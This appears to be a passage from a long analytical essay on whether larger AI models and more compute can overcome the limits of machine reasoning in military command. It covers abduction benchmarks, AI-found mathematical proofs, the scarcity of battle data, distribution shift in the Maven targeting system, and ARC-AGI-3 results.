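Researchers have built many tests of abductive reasoning in language models, and larger models do better on most of them. Salimi and colleagues ran a set of these tests on models with 3 billion or more parameters, giving each model one direct instruction per task. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The first three models belong to one family and differ mainly in size.

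| Task | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what links two events (ART) | 65.8 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Solve a long detective story (True Detective) | 21.9 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Solve a murder mystery (MuSR) | 54.8 | 58.0 | 62.8 | 68.0 | 60.8 | 92.1 |
| Supply a missing premise (NeuLR) | 10.0 | 15.2 | 43.2 | 52.4 | 70.8 | not given |
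| Supply a missing fact (ProofWriter) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 21.5 | not given |
| Explain an unusual outcome (UNcommonsense) | 6.5 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 61.5 | not given |

The last row gives the share of comparisons in which the model's explanation beat an enhanced version of one written by crowd workers. This task comes closest to what Hunter and Bowen say is impossible, because its outcomes are chosen to resist stereotyped explanations, and its scores show one of the steepest rises. The long stories, whose clues are scattered through the text, are probably more like an intelligence officer's problem. Model size helped much less on these, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o on the murder stories.

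In November 2026, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 27 sets of tasks. The best model scored 73.3 per cent on fifty of the True Detective stories, far above the human average in the earlier survey but below the best human solvers, who exceed 80. The stories are public, so some of that gain may come from memorisation. Larger models again scored higher. Three Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 4 and 27 billion parameters averaged 25, 39 and 51 per cent when they answered directly. In Google's Gemma family, the averages rose from 37 to 41 to 55.

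The models were much worse at proposing explanations than at recognising them, as the argument from logic would lead one to expect. On ART they averaged 84.5 per cent when choosing between explanations and 38.2 per cent when writing their own. Part of this gap may come from the marking, because another model judged the written answers against a single reference explanation, and a good explanation that differs from the reference can be marked wrong. Salimi and colleagues did not systematically measure how reliable that judge was.

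Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Asking for written reasoning raised one small model's score from 13.3 to 68.0 per cent on NeuLR, where the answer follows from a chain of premises. It lowered scores on some open-ended tasks, including one where GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent. Longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower accuracy, perhaps because harder problems lead to longer chains.

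The most worrying result for a headquarters concerns evidence that arrives in stages. In one task, models had to name the group behind a series of cyber-attacks from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence presented over four to six turns. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. An intelligence section that behaved like this would be of little use after its first report. But the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning for this task or set it to the minimum, and the eight models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026. The result therefore shows little about what extra inference-time compute would do. No human analysts took the test, so it is unknown how often they would have changed their answers.

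When people and models faced the same questions, they had trouble with the same ones. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 ART items to 120 people and several models. In one item, a man works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that a phone rang during a performance. People were right 78.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 48.7 per cent on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong. The models also tended to write longer reasoning on items that took people longer, after allowing for the length of the text.

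Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models reason about the items and don't simply remember the answers. Some of the shared failures may be due to bad questions, since people did no better on them than a coin toss, and Arthur accepts that similar errors don't prove a similar process. But the study does suggest that the human standard is less fixed than it seemed. The average person scored 91.4 per cent in the figures the survey used and 78.8 per cent in this study, which used harder items and told people to be quick. That difference is three times the gap between GPT-5.4 and the human average in the table.

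None of these tests is about war, and most have a known answer, but they do count against the claim that scale has no effect on abduction. If machines were inherently incapable of abduction, their performance shouldn't improve so regularly with size.

### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics now supplies evidence that a machine can have an idea that is new to everybody. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could deny this and say that the tests above only ask for familiar explanations. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results found by AI, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast program can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, if the usual assumptions of the field hold. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by Aaronson, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years.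 Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a quick random test can detect errors. Moshkovitz described the new one as "some alien craziness" rather than the long code or the short code, either of which would have been familiar.

Other results contradicted what most experts believed, so the models can't simply have repeated the prevailing view. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that most experts agreed with Erdős until an OpenAI model exceeded his limit in May 2026, with a construction "totally different" from the square grid people had used. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative,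 though human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

Matrix multiplication is a similar case. The time needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers grows as a power of their width. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues saying they were extremely confident that the power was 2. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4.

Inventing a code follows a pattern close to Peirce's abduction. If an object with these properties existed, the theorem would follow, so it is worth looking for one. It is not strictly abduction, because the code doesn't explain an observed fact. Wilcox and Metcalf write that the algorithms behind generative AI will by design inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. That can no longer be defended as a general claim about what such systems can produce.

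The better reply is that a program such as Lean can confirm a mathematical proof even if nobody understands it. When Aaronson wrote, it appeared that humans had so far understood almost none of the new proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from an AI. That is tolerable when a program has checked every line, but a commander who received an equally strange plan would have no such check. Checking also helps to produce ideas, because a program can grade thousands of attempts, both in training and in use. Guesses about what an enemy general intends can't be graded this way, and even after the battle the staff often can't tell whether it read the enemy correctly or the plan worked for some other reason.

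This reply is strong, but it changes the argument. On this version, a machine trained on data can form new hypotheses, and the difficulty is in testing them. More compute will then produce more possible readings of the enemy without showing which is true, but the same holds for more thought by a human staff. Some hypotheses about an enemy are fairly easy to check, such as by sending a drone to the dam. When a hypothesis can't be checked, an officer's guess isn't guaranteed to be right either.

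### Undecidability

Hunter and Bowen's second argument from logic concerns undecidability, which they describe in a note as "the biggest hurdle we identify" for AI in command. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

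They support the point with a card game. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) showed how to set up a game of Magic so that the cards carry out the steps of any computer program. The first player wins if and only if the program stops, so no method can always work out who will win. The construction uses tournament-legal decks, involves no chance or hidden cards, and forces every move by both players. Others have proved the same kind of result for the computer game Civilization, and *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds another card game. They argue that if games are already undecidable, war must be at least as hard to predict.

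The theorem about Magic: The Gathering rules out any single method that is right about every possible position. It doesn't prevent a program from being right about most of the positions that arise in actual games, or from playing well. Software can play Magic without solving the halting problem, just as people do.

The theorem also depends on games that can go on without limit. A commander's questions usually have a deadline, such as whether the enemy can reach the bridge by Friday. A model of the battle with a finite number of states and a fixed end is decidable in principle, since a computer could check every possibility given enough time and memory. In practice there would be far too many to check, but that is a limit of compute, not of logic. Chess also has too many possibilities to check, yet chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades without solving the game.

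Undecidability limits human commanders as much as it limits AI. In the Magic construction the players have no choices left, so a human judge watching the game has only the same rules and cards to work from. If human thought is a kind of computation, Turing's proof applies to it. If it isn't, someone would still have to show that people can reliably answer questions no program can, and nobody has. Hunter and Bowen could answer that a general makes an informed guess rather than calculating the outcome, but a program can guess too. Turing's proof rules out only a guarantee of being right every time, which no general has ever had and no amount of compute can provide.

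## What war supplies as training data

Even a machine that could form and weigh any hypothesis would need evidence, and armies collect two kinds. Sensor records are pictures, sounds and signals from drones, satellites, microphones and radio receivers. Decision records show what a commander knew, which courses of action the staff proposed, which one the commander ordered and the result. A model can learn to find a tank from sensor records, but it needs decision records to learn whether attacking the tank was wise, and war produces far fewer of those.

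### Plenty of footage

Ukraine has an enormous archive of sensor records. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Ukraine has gathered millions of hours of video since the Russian invasion of 2022, as well as systematic combat statistics.

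Part of the archive is ready for training. In Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov speaks of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. An annotated image is labelled with what it shows, such as a tank and its position in the frame, so that software can check the model's answer against the label. Neural networks trained on this material already detect ground and air targets in Delta, Ukraine's battle management system.

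In March 2026 Fedorov opened the archive to Ukrainian companies and to allies. A defence ministry official told UNITED24 Media that developers send their code to a secure platform, which trains the model, and that they can't copy the footage. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as a source of strategic leverage for Kyiv. The archive also lets allies train models on data from a war they aren't fighting. An older Brookings commentary, *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, held that armed forces had nothing like the labelled data that internet companies get from their users for free. That is no longer true of images of the Ukrainian front, though someone still has to pay for the labelling.

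Some developers worry more about how data is labelled than how much of it they have. Walrus, a pseudonymous developer who builds drone software for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that the difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, and that the quality of the data matters far more than the quality of the model. Another developer, known as Jack, said that spotting a long-range attack drone from far away and tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres require separate training and testing. Merlin Hipp, whose German company has trained its system on millions of videos, puts more weight on quantity.

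Compute clearly helps with this kind of data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from one company's satellites. Software can do the first pass, and with more computers it can review more images. More data and more compute therefore help with recognising objects, roughly as believers in scaling would expect.

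Footage of a burning vehicle doesn't show why a commander sent it down that road, but an army could record the reasons too. If Ukrainian headquarters kept every order, estimate and message and linked them to the video, they might build up many thousands of decision records from small engagements. At the level of platoons and companies, data is scarce partly because armies don't save more of it. Better record-keeping can't help much with larger battles and whole wars, because there have been too few of them.

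### Few wars and not many battles

The standard list of wars, from the Correlates of War project, contains 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016) checked the list against the project's own rules and found that more than 30 per cent of the wars needed at least one basic entry revised: whether the war happened, who took part, who started it or how it ended. A model trained only on this list would have fewer than a hundred examples, some of which contain errors.

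The project also covers civil wars and wars between non-state groups. Its download page, Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816*, lists the data file for wars between non-state groups at about seven kilobytes, or roughly three pages of text.

Battles are more numerous than wars. Min (2021), in *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)*, collected the dates and outcomes of 1,708 battles in more than ninety wars, an average of about 18 per war. Min writes that most earlier statistical work had treated a whole war as one case, so scholars hadn't systematically tested long-standing views of what happens inside wars. Min wanted to study how fighting affects how long wars last and how they end, which takes less detail about each battle than comparing tactics would.

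Researchers can add battles from further back in history. *Conflict Events Worldwide Since 1468BC* introduces a dataset that begins in the Bronze Age, but it notes that a conflict in medieval India is hard to describe in as much detail as the First World War. Less is known about older battles, and the armies in them used weapons that nobody uses now.

### How many battles a comparison takes

Suppose one tactic wins 60 per cent of the time and another wins 50 per cent. An army that doesn't know this wants to find out from its records which is better. A standard formula gives the number of battles it needs for each tactic:

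$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, 0.6 and 0.5. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level, the risk of finding a difference when there is none, at 5 per cent. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 per cent. The top of the fraction is 2.8² × (0.24 + 0.25), or about 3.84, and the bottom is 0.01, so n is about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388. The army therefore needs about 390 battles for each tactic, or 780 in all.

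The 780 battles would make up almost half of Min's dataset, and they would have to be comparable, with similar forces, ground and aims. Borodino and the Battle of the Bulge, for example, are too different to compare.

The number depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If the better tactic won 80 per cent of the time, about 40 battles with each tactic would be enough. If it won 55 per cent, the army would need about 1,565 with each. A staff can therefore identify a terrible tactic from relatively few records, but it needs many more to choose between two respectable ones, which is the choice it usually faces. Errors in the records raise the number further. If a tenth of the outcomes are wrong at random, a gap of 10 points between the tactics appears to be 8, and the requirement rises from 390 battles each to about 610.

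The right choice also depends on circumstances. If four yes-or-no conditions matter, such as darkness, rain, air cover and surprise, there are 16 combinations. Testing each one separately would take 16 × 780 battles, or 12,480. A statistical model can use fewer battles if it assumes, for instance, that darkness has the same effect in rain as in dry weather, but its answer may be wrong if that assumption is false.

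More compute doesn't lower these figures, because they depend on how much information the list of wins and losses contains. Richer records would help, because a battle also shows how fast the columns moved, when the ammunition ran out and which radio failed. An analyst who knows these things can learn something from a single battle, and a model may be able to as well.

### When more records repeat the same mistake

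Real commanders, unlike those in the example so far, choose tactics they think will suit the situation. This can make the records badly misleading. Suppose an army has records of 800 river crossings, half by bridge and half by ford.

| Defence of the far bank | Successful by bridge | Successful by ford |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 256 of 320 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Strong | 24 of 80 (30%) | 128 of 320 (40%) |
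| All crossings | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The ford succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the alternative, whether the bank is strongly or weakly held. When all the crossings are combined, it appears to succeed 20 points less often, because commanders used it mainly against strongly held banks. Data from eight million crossings by commanders with the same habits would lead to the same wrong conclusion with greater statistical confidence.

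If the records include the strength of the defence, an analyst can correct for it by comparing crossings that faced similar defences. But often the commander judged that strength from something nobody wrote down, such as how nervous the scouts looked when they came back. In those cases, neither data on more crossings nor a larger model can correct the comparison, unless some other detail in the records reveals the missing fact.

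A model trained to predict these records would learn, correctly, that bridge crossings succeed more often. Its prediction would hold as long as commanders kept choosing as they did before, but would fail once a commander used it to decide where to cross. This matters for language models because they are also first trained to predict.

Nobody observes what would have happened under the option not taken. When a battalion uses the ford and loses ten vehicles, no record shows how many it would have lost at the bridge. Medical researchers get around this by assigning treatments at random, so that the groups of patients differ only by chance. An army can do the same in exercises, or in simulated battles if it trusts the simulation, but no commander would choose a real crossing at random. Occasionally an accident has a similar effect. If a storm destroys the bridges along a whole front, units have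 to use fords whether the defences they face are weak or strong. A few dozen crossings of that kind may be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones.

Even a clear success can be hard to attribute to a commander's decisions. A battalion might get across a river because of fog, because the enemy's artillery had run out of shells, or because a neighbouring unit drew off the reserves. The commander may have made a hundred decisions that night, but the record contains only one result for all of them. That result may not even be the relevant one if the crossing led to the battalion being encircled two days later.

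Better models could help somewhat. War diaries and interviews contain many details that no dataset has, and a language model could read them far faster than historians can, recording the weather, the supplies and the strength of the defence for each battle. The data would then include some causes that are now missing, but not what the diarist or interviewee didn't know or preferred not to mention.

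Human commanders learn from the same muddled experience. A general who has won three times by crossing at a bridge may well conclude that bridges are best. But officers can ask a commander why he chose a ford, and they can sometimes inspect the riverbank themselves. A model has only the written record unless someone gives it a way to request more information.

### False records and old ones

Internet companies mostly learn from people who have no reason to mislead them, but an army has to learn about an enemy who does. Brookings points out that adversaries try to stop their opponents from collecting data, or to make them collect the wrong data. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German intelligence that a large army group in south-east England would land near Calais. A model trained on those radio intercepts would have learned patterns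 of activity for divisions that didn't exist, and more intercepts would have increased its confidence in them. The German staff also believed the army group was real. To correct the error, either a model or a human staff would need a different source that the enemy doesn't control.

Records also go out of date as armies change their equipment and how they use it. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage comes from constantly updating its data. Neither Fairlamb nor the developers interviewed for the article gave a figure for how quickly a model or tactic loses its value, and that rate would matter more than the size of the archive.

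Suppose, for illustration, that an army records 120 comparable battles every six months, and that every record loses half its value in the same time. The newest batch counts as 120 battles, the one before it as 60, and the one before that as 30. However long the war lasts, the archive is never worth more than 240 new battles. The army would never reach the 780 it needs to compare two tactics, even though its archive might hold thousands of battles. It would get further by collecting faster, or by concentrating on knowledge that keeps its value. Data on a river's width or a truck's fuel consumption stays useful for years, but the radio frequency of an enemy drone may soon change.

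### The school in Minab

Old data can also do harm when a model is used, however well the model was trained. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. In March a preliminary American inquiry found the United States at fault. Officers at Central Command, which directed the campaign, had set the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026).

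The school had once stood inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school later had its own website, as Air Force Times reported. An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry and should have been replaced years ago, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

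Three people told CNN that the software for developing targets also included alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI seems to have played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, though a smaller one than its critics first suspected. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and old images. Some Central Command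 staff had expected Maven, the targeting platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. These details appear in CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reports. The Ukrainian magazine Focus names Bloomberg as their source.

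None of these accounts says that an AI system picked the school as a target. They also don't explain how some staff could rely on Maven for warnings while officials ignored warnings they already had. The Pentagon's own report might explain this, but in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

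A larger model inside Maven couldn't have used the analyst's note unless somebody had connected Maven to the system that held it. The army didn't need more data about Minab either, since that other system already had what it needed. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing new satellite images with old ones, or simply by searching the internet. That is plausible, because the school had a website. But officials ignored the other warnings, and a better one would have saved nobody if they had ignored it too.

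### Learning from everything else people have written

Believers in scaling have a good answer to the shortage of battle records. They can argue that a general language model needs few military examples because it has been trained on histories, memoirs, doctrine, engineering manuals and much of the rest of human writing. Such a model doesn't need records of 780 earlier crossings to answer the question about the river. It can infer that sixty vehicles will take a long time to cross in single file, and its training data includes many accounts of tired drivers getting stuck in the dark.

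Officers learn in much the same way. No general has fought 780 comparable battles, and most officers have seen very few. They study past campaigns and add what they know about machines, weather and people. If a shortage of battles made it impossible to learn command, human commanders couldn't have learned it either. A sceptic has to say what else humans learn from. One candidate is a lifetime of dealing with people in person, and it is an open question how much of that a model can learn from text.

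GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks quickly and the recent proofs in mathematics are good evidence that general models can do things they have seen few examples of. But developers can produce as much practice in mathematics as they can pay for, which they can't do with real battles.

The evidence for war itself is much thinner. Defense One (2026) explained in March that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is part of Maven. Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon says in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven generated courses of action for American strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. His account is evidence that Maven was used, but not of how good its advice was or how much of it came from Claude. A proper test would train one of two copies of a model further on military records, then give both the same unfamiliar planning problems.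 If they did equally well, the shortage of military examples would hardly matter.

Histories have the same gaps as battle records. Thousands of books describe Waterloo, but it remains one battle, and no author knows what would have happened if Napoleon had attacked earlier in the day. Historians know the outcome, which tends to make the winner's plan look wiser than it was. They also write more about famous battles than about the dull ones where the same plan failed. A model trained on all these histories may be able to describe in detail how an attack across a river fails, but not estimate how often such attacks fail.

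Armies could add material that no public model has seen. The classified training that Stanley has described to Congress could include orders, staff estimates and reports written after operations, some of which give the options a commander rejected and the reasons. These papers would record what the commander knew at the time, which the crossing records in the example did not, but they couldn't show how the rejected options would have turned out.

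AI would help least with the decision whether to fight at all. Ninety-five wars in almost two centuries are too few to work out reliable odds, and hardly any two are alike. With or without AI, a government that has pushed an invader back to the border and is deciding whether to go further has to reason from loose analogies and from what it knows about the people on the other side.

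## When combat differs from the training data

A model trained on an army's records learns from past fighting, but a commander uses it in new fighting. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions a model learned from and the conditions it is used in. Every war brings some shift. How much harm it does, and whether more data would help, depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

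Let *x* be what a sensor or report shows, and let *y* be what the staff wants to know, such as whether a vehicle is a tank.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs from the training data, while P(y|x), the probability that a given picture shows a tank, stays the same. For example, a network trained on pictures of tanks in the desert might have to find tanks in snow. Training it on pictures taken in snow will help, but more desert pictures will do little.

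Label shift is a change in how often each type of case occurs, P(y), while each type looks the same as before. For example, software might flag 90 per cent of tanks and mistakenly flag 5 per cent of other vehicles. On an armoured front where 500 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks, 450 of its 475 alarms are right (95 per cent). Near a town where only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks, 18 of its 67 alarms are right (27 per cent). The software is equally good at telling tanks from other vehicles in both places. A staff that knows the new frequency can correct for it with Bayes' rule, without retraining the software.

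Concept shift means that the same signs come to mean something else, so P(y|x) itself changes. Early in the war in Ukraine, a quiet radio band was a fair sign that no drone was near. Then both armies began to fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't touch and which sends no radio signal. A model that had learned to treat a quiet band as safe would now be dangerous, and a larger archive from the earlier period would only make it more so. It needs cases from after the change, and there are few of those at first. (An enemy may also bring about such a change on purpose.)

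### A ceiling on the error

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a rule learned in one setting can do in another:

$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + D + \lambda$$

Here e_old is the model's error rate in the old setting and e_new is its error rate in the new one. D measures how different the settings are for this type of model. It is the largest change between the two settings in how often any two rules the model could have learned disagree. For example, one rule might identify tanks by the shape of the turret, and another by a dark box on paler ground. Under fresh snow, a tank can be as white as the field. If the two rules disagree on 1 desert picture in 100 but on 31 snow pictures in 100, D is at least 30 percentage points.

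The last term, λ, is the sum of two error rates for the single rule that does best across both settings: its error rate in the old setting and its error rate in the new one.

The proof starts with the snow pictures that the model gets wrong. On each one, either the best single rule is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in the snow than in the desert, and they can disagree on a desert picture only if one of them is wrong about it. Adding up these error rates and D gives the formula.

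Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of desert pictures wrong, D is 30 points and λ is 5 points. Its error in the snow can then be as high as 37 per cent. If unlimited desert pictures and compute cut the desert error to zero, the error in the snow could still be as high as 35 per cent.

The 35 per cent figure is only a ceiling. A model that happened to learn the turret rule might get just 3 per cent of snow pictures wrong. Developers can also lower the ceiling by changing the training data. If they replace half of the desert pictures with snow pictures, D falls by half, to 15 points, and the ceiling falls to 22 per cent if the other terms stay the same. Supporters of scaling can argue more generally that a model trained on nearly everything will rarely be given anything very different from its training data.

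Broader data helps a model less when signs change their meaning. If a quiet radio band meant safety before and means danger now, no single rule that looks only at the band can be right both times, so λ is large. It helps to give the model another input, such as the date or a report that the enemy has fibre-optic drones, so that it can apply one rule before the change and another after it.

A larger model has no clear effect on the formula's result, because it can lower λ by representing a better joint rule but can also raise D by representing pairs of rules that disagree more. For a very flexible network, D may come close to 100 points, and then the formula rules out no level of error. So we can't use the theorem to predict whether large models will fail in unfamiliar conditions. The proof holds for any fixed rule, so the theorem also applies to an officer who uses a rule learned in the last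 war.

### Maven outside the desert

The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and has since grown into today's targeting platform. Most of the early footage came from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that the algorithms became good enough in deserts, but that their accuracy then fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, puts the success rate in Afghanistan at 70 per cent.

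In Ukraine the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow, had trouble with Russian tanks, and couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. That range covers all these difficulties together, so the effect of snow alone can't be worked out from it.

Then the scores started to recover. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv, and contractors retrained the algorithms on them. This supports the reply to the theorem, since data from the new setting improved the scores and more desert footage could not have. But collecting the data and retraining took time. According to the review, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and Manson points out that an army most wants the speed of AI in the opening days of a war.

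The obvious remedy is to collect data before a war starts. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese ships for a possible war over Taiwan. An algorithm can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that its accuracy is still unsatisfactory despite an enormous amount of data. On a boat with one camera, a splash of seawater on the lens can interrupt the tracking. A second camera might solve this input problem more cheaply than collecting more pictures.

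Maven's troubles are only weak evidence about scale, because its recognition models were specialised, each trained for its own objects. A general model trained on pictures from everywhere might perform differently. There is also no comparison with people. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. An analyst who had just come from Iraq would also have made mistakes identifying snow-covered tanks in Ukraine, but surely would not have needed 10,000 labelled pictures to improve.

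For a commander, an unnoticed fall in accuracy is worse than a known one. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a targeting algorithm that was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. If a model's stated confidence fell along with its accuracy, the staff would know to send a patrol to check. A CSET study of decision-support systems recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use such a system, and that units recertify regularly. These measures are sensible for an obvious change, such as a move from desert to jungle, but less useful when the enemy has changed what a quiet radio band means and nobody has noticed.

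### Surprises that nobody announced

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON on unannounced changes of this kind. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* explains that the programme was started because AI had mastered games with rigid rules but adapted poorly to an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. Ten teams designed AI agents, and six tested them.

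The testers kept the novelties secret from the agents' designers. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same people had often designed an agent and chosen the novelties for testing it, so the novelties weren't really unanticipated. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and in a further domain of military relevance. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition. If the game were chess, the opponent might use a new opening, rooks and bishops might swap places, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay, or a player might win by capturing one piece of each kind.

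Each trial began with ordinary games. The testers then introduced the novelty without warning and measured how far performance fell and whether it recovered. They also tested a standard program that could not adapt, and used it as the baseline. Suppose the standard program won 80 per cent of its games before the change and 30 per cent afterwards, while the agent won 60 per cent afterwards. The agent's reaction score is its win rate after the change divided by the standard program's win rate before it, which is 60/80, or 0.75. The agent's share of the two programs' later performance is 60/(60 + 30), or 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no advantage.

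Holder and colleagues found that agents could cope with a novelty without accurately detecting it, because some approaches never depended on the thing that had changed. Being able to describe the novelty didn't help agents much in adapting to it. Agents that could act were able to find out what had changed, while an image classifier, which could only look, needed somebody to supply labels. The researchers also found no clear way to predict how hard a novelty would be. This makes it difficult to certify a system for war, because testers can't tell which novelty it will fail on, even if it has handled many others.

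SAIL-ON mostly tried new designs rather than larger models, and it ended before reasoning models arrived. Its researchers also doubted that reinforcement learning would suit an agent in a changed world, because the method typically needs millions of attempts and the agent gets only a few.

### Learning a game without its rules

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of whether this doubt applies to large models (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In each game, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of possible actions, with no instructions and no stated aim. It has to act to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers built each game to differ from existing video games and from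 the other games in the set, and they keep 110 of the 135 games private.

The score rewards learning from few actions. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model earns (10/20)², or 25 per cent. Testers stop a run at five times the human baseline, so a model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 per cent.

In March the best frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, and the three others tested did worse. All four left nearly all the levels unfinished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, the next generation of models. Sceptics had fair grounds that spring to call frontier models helpless in a truly unfamiliar setting.

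That was no longer true by September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 81.2 per cent.

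The claim that humans "can solve" every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

A model can now enter an environment it has no examples of, work out the rules by experiment, and act on them with less trial and error than most people. This is strong evidence that a system trained on past data can cope with some situations outside it. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and what each control did, much as a good staff takes notes on arriving in a new sector.

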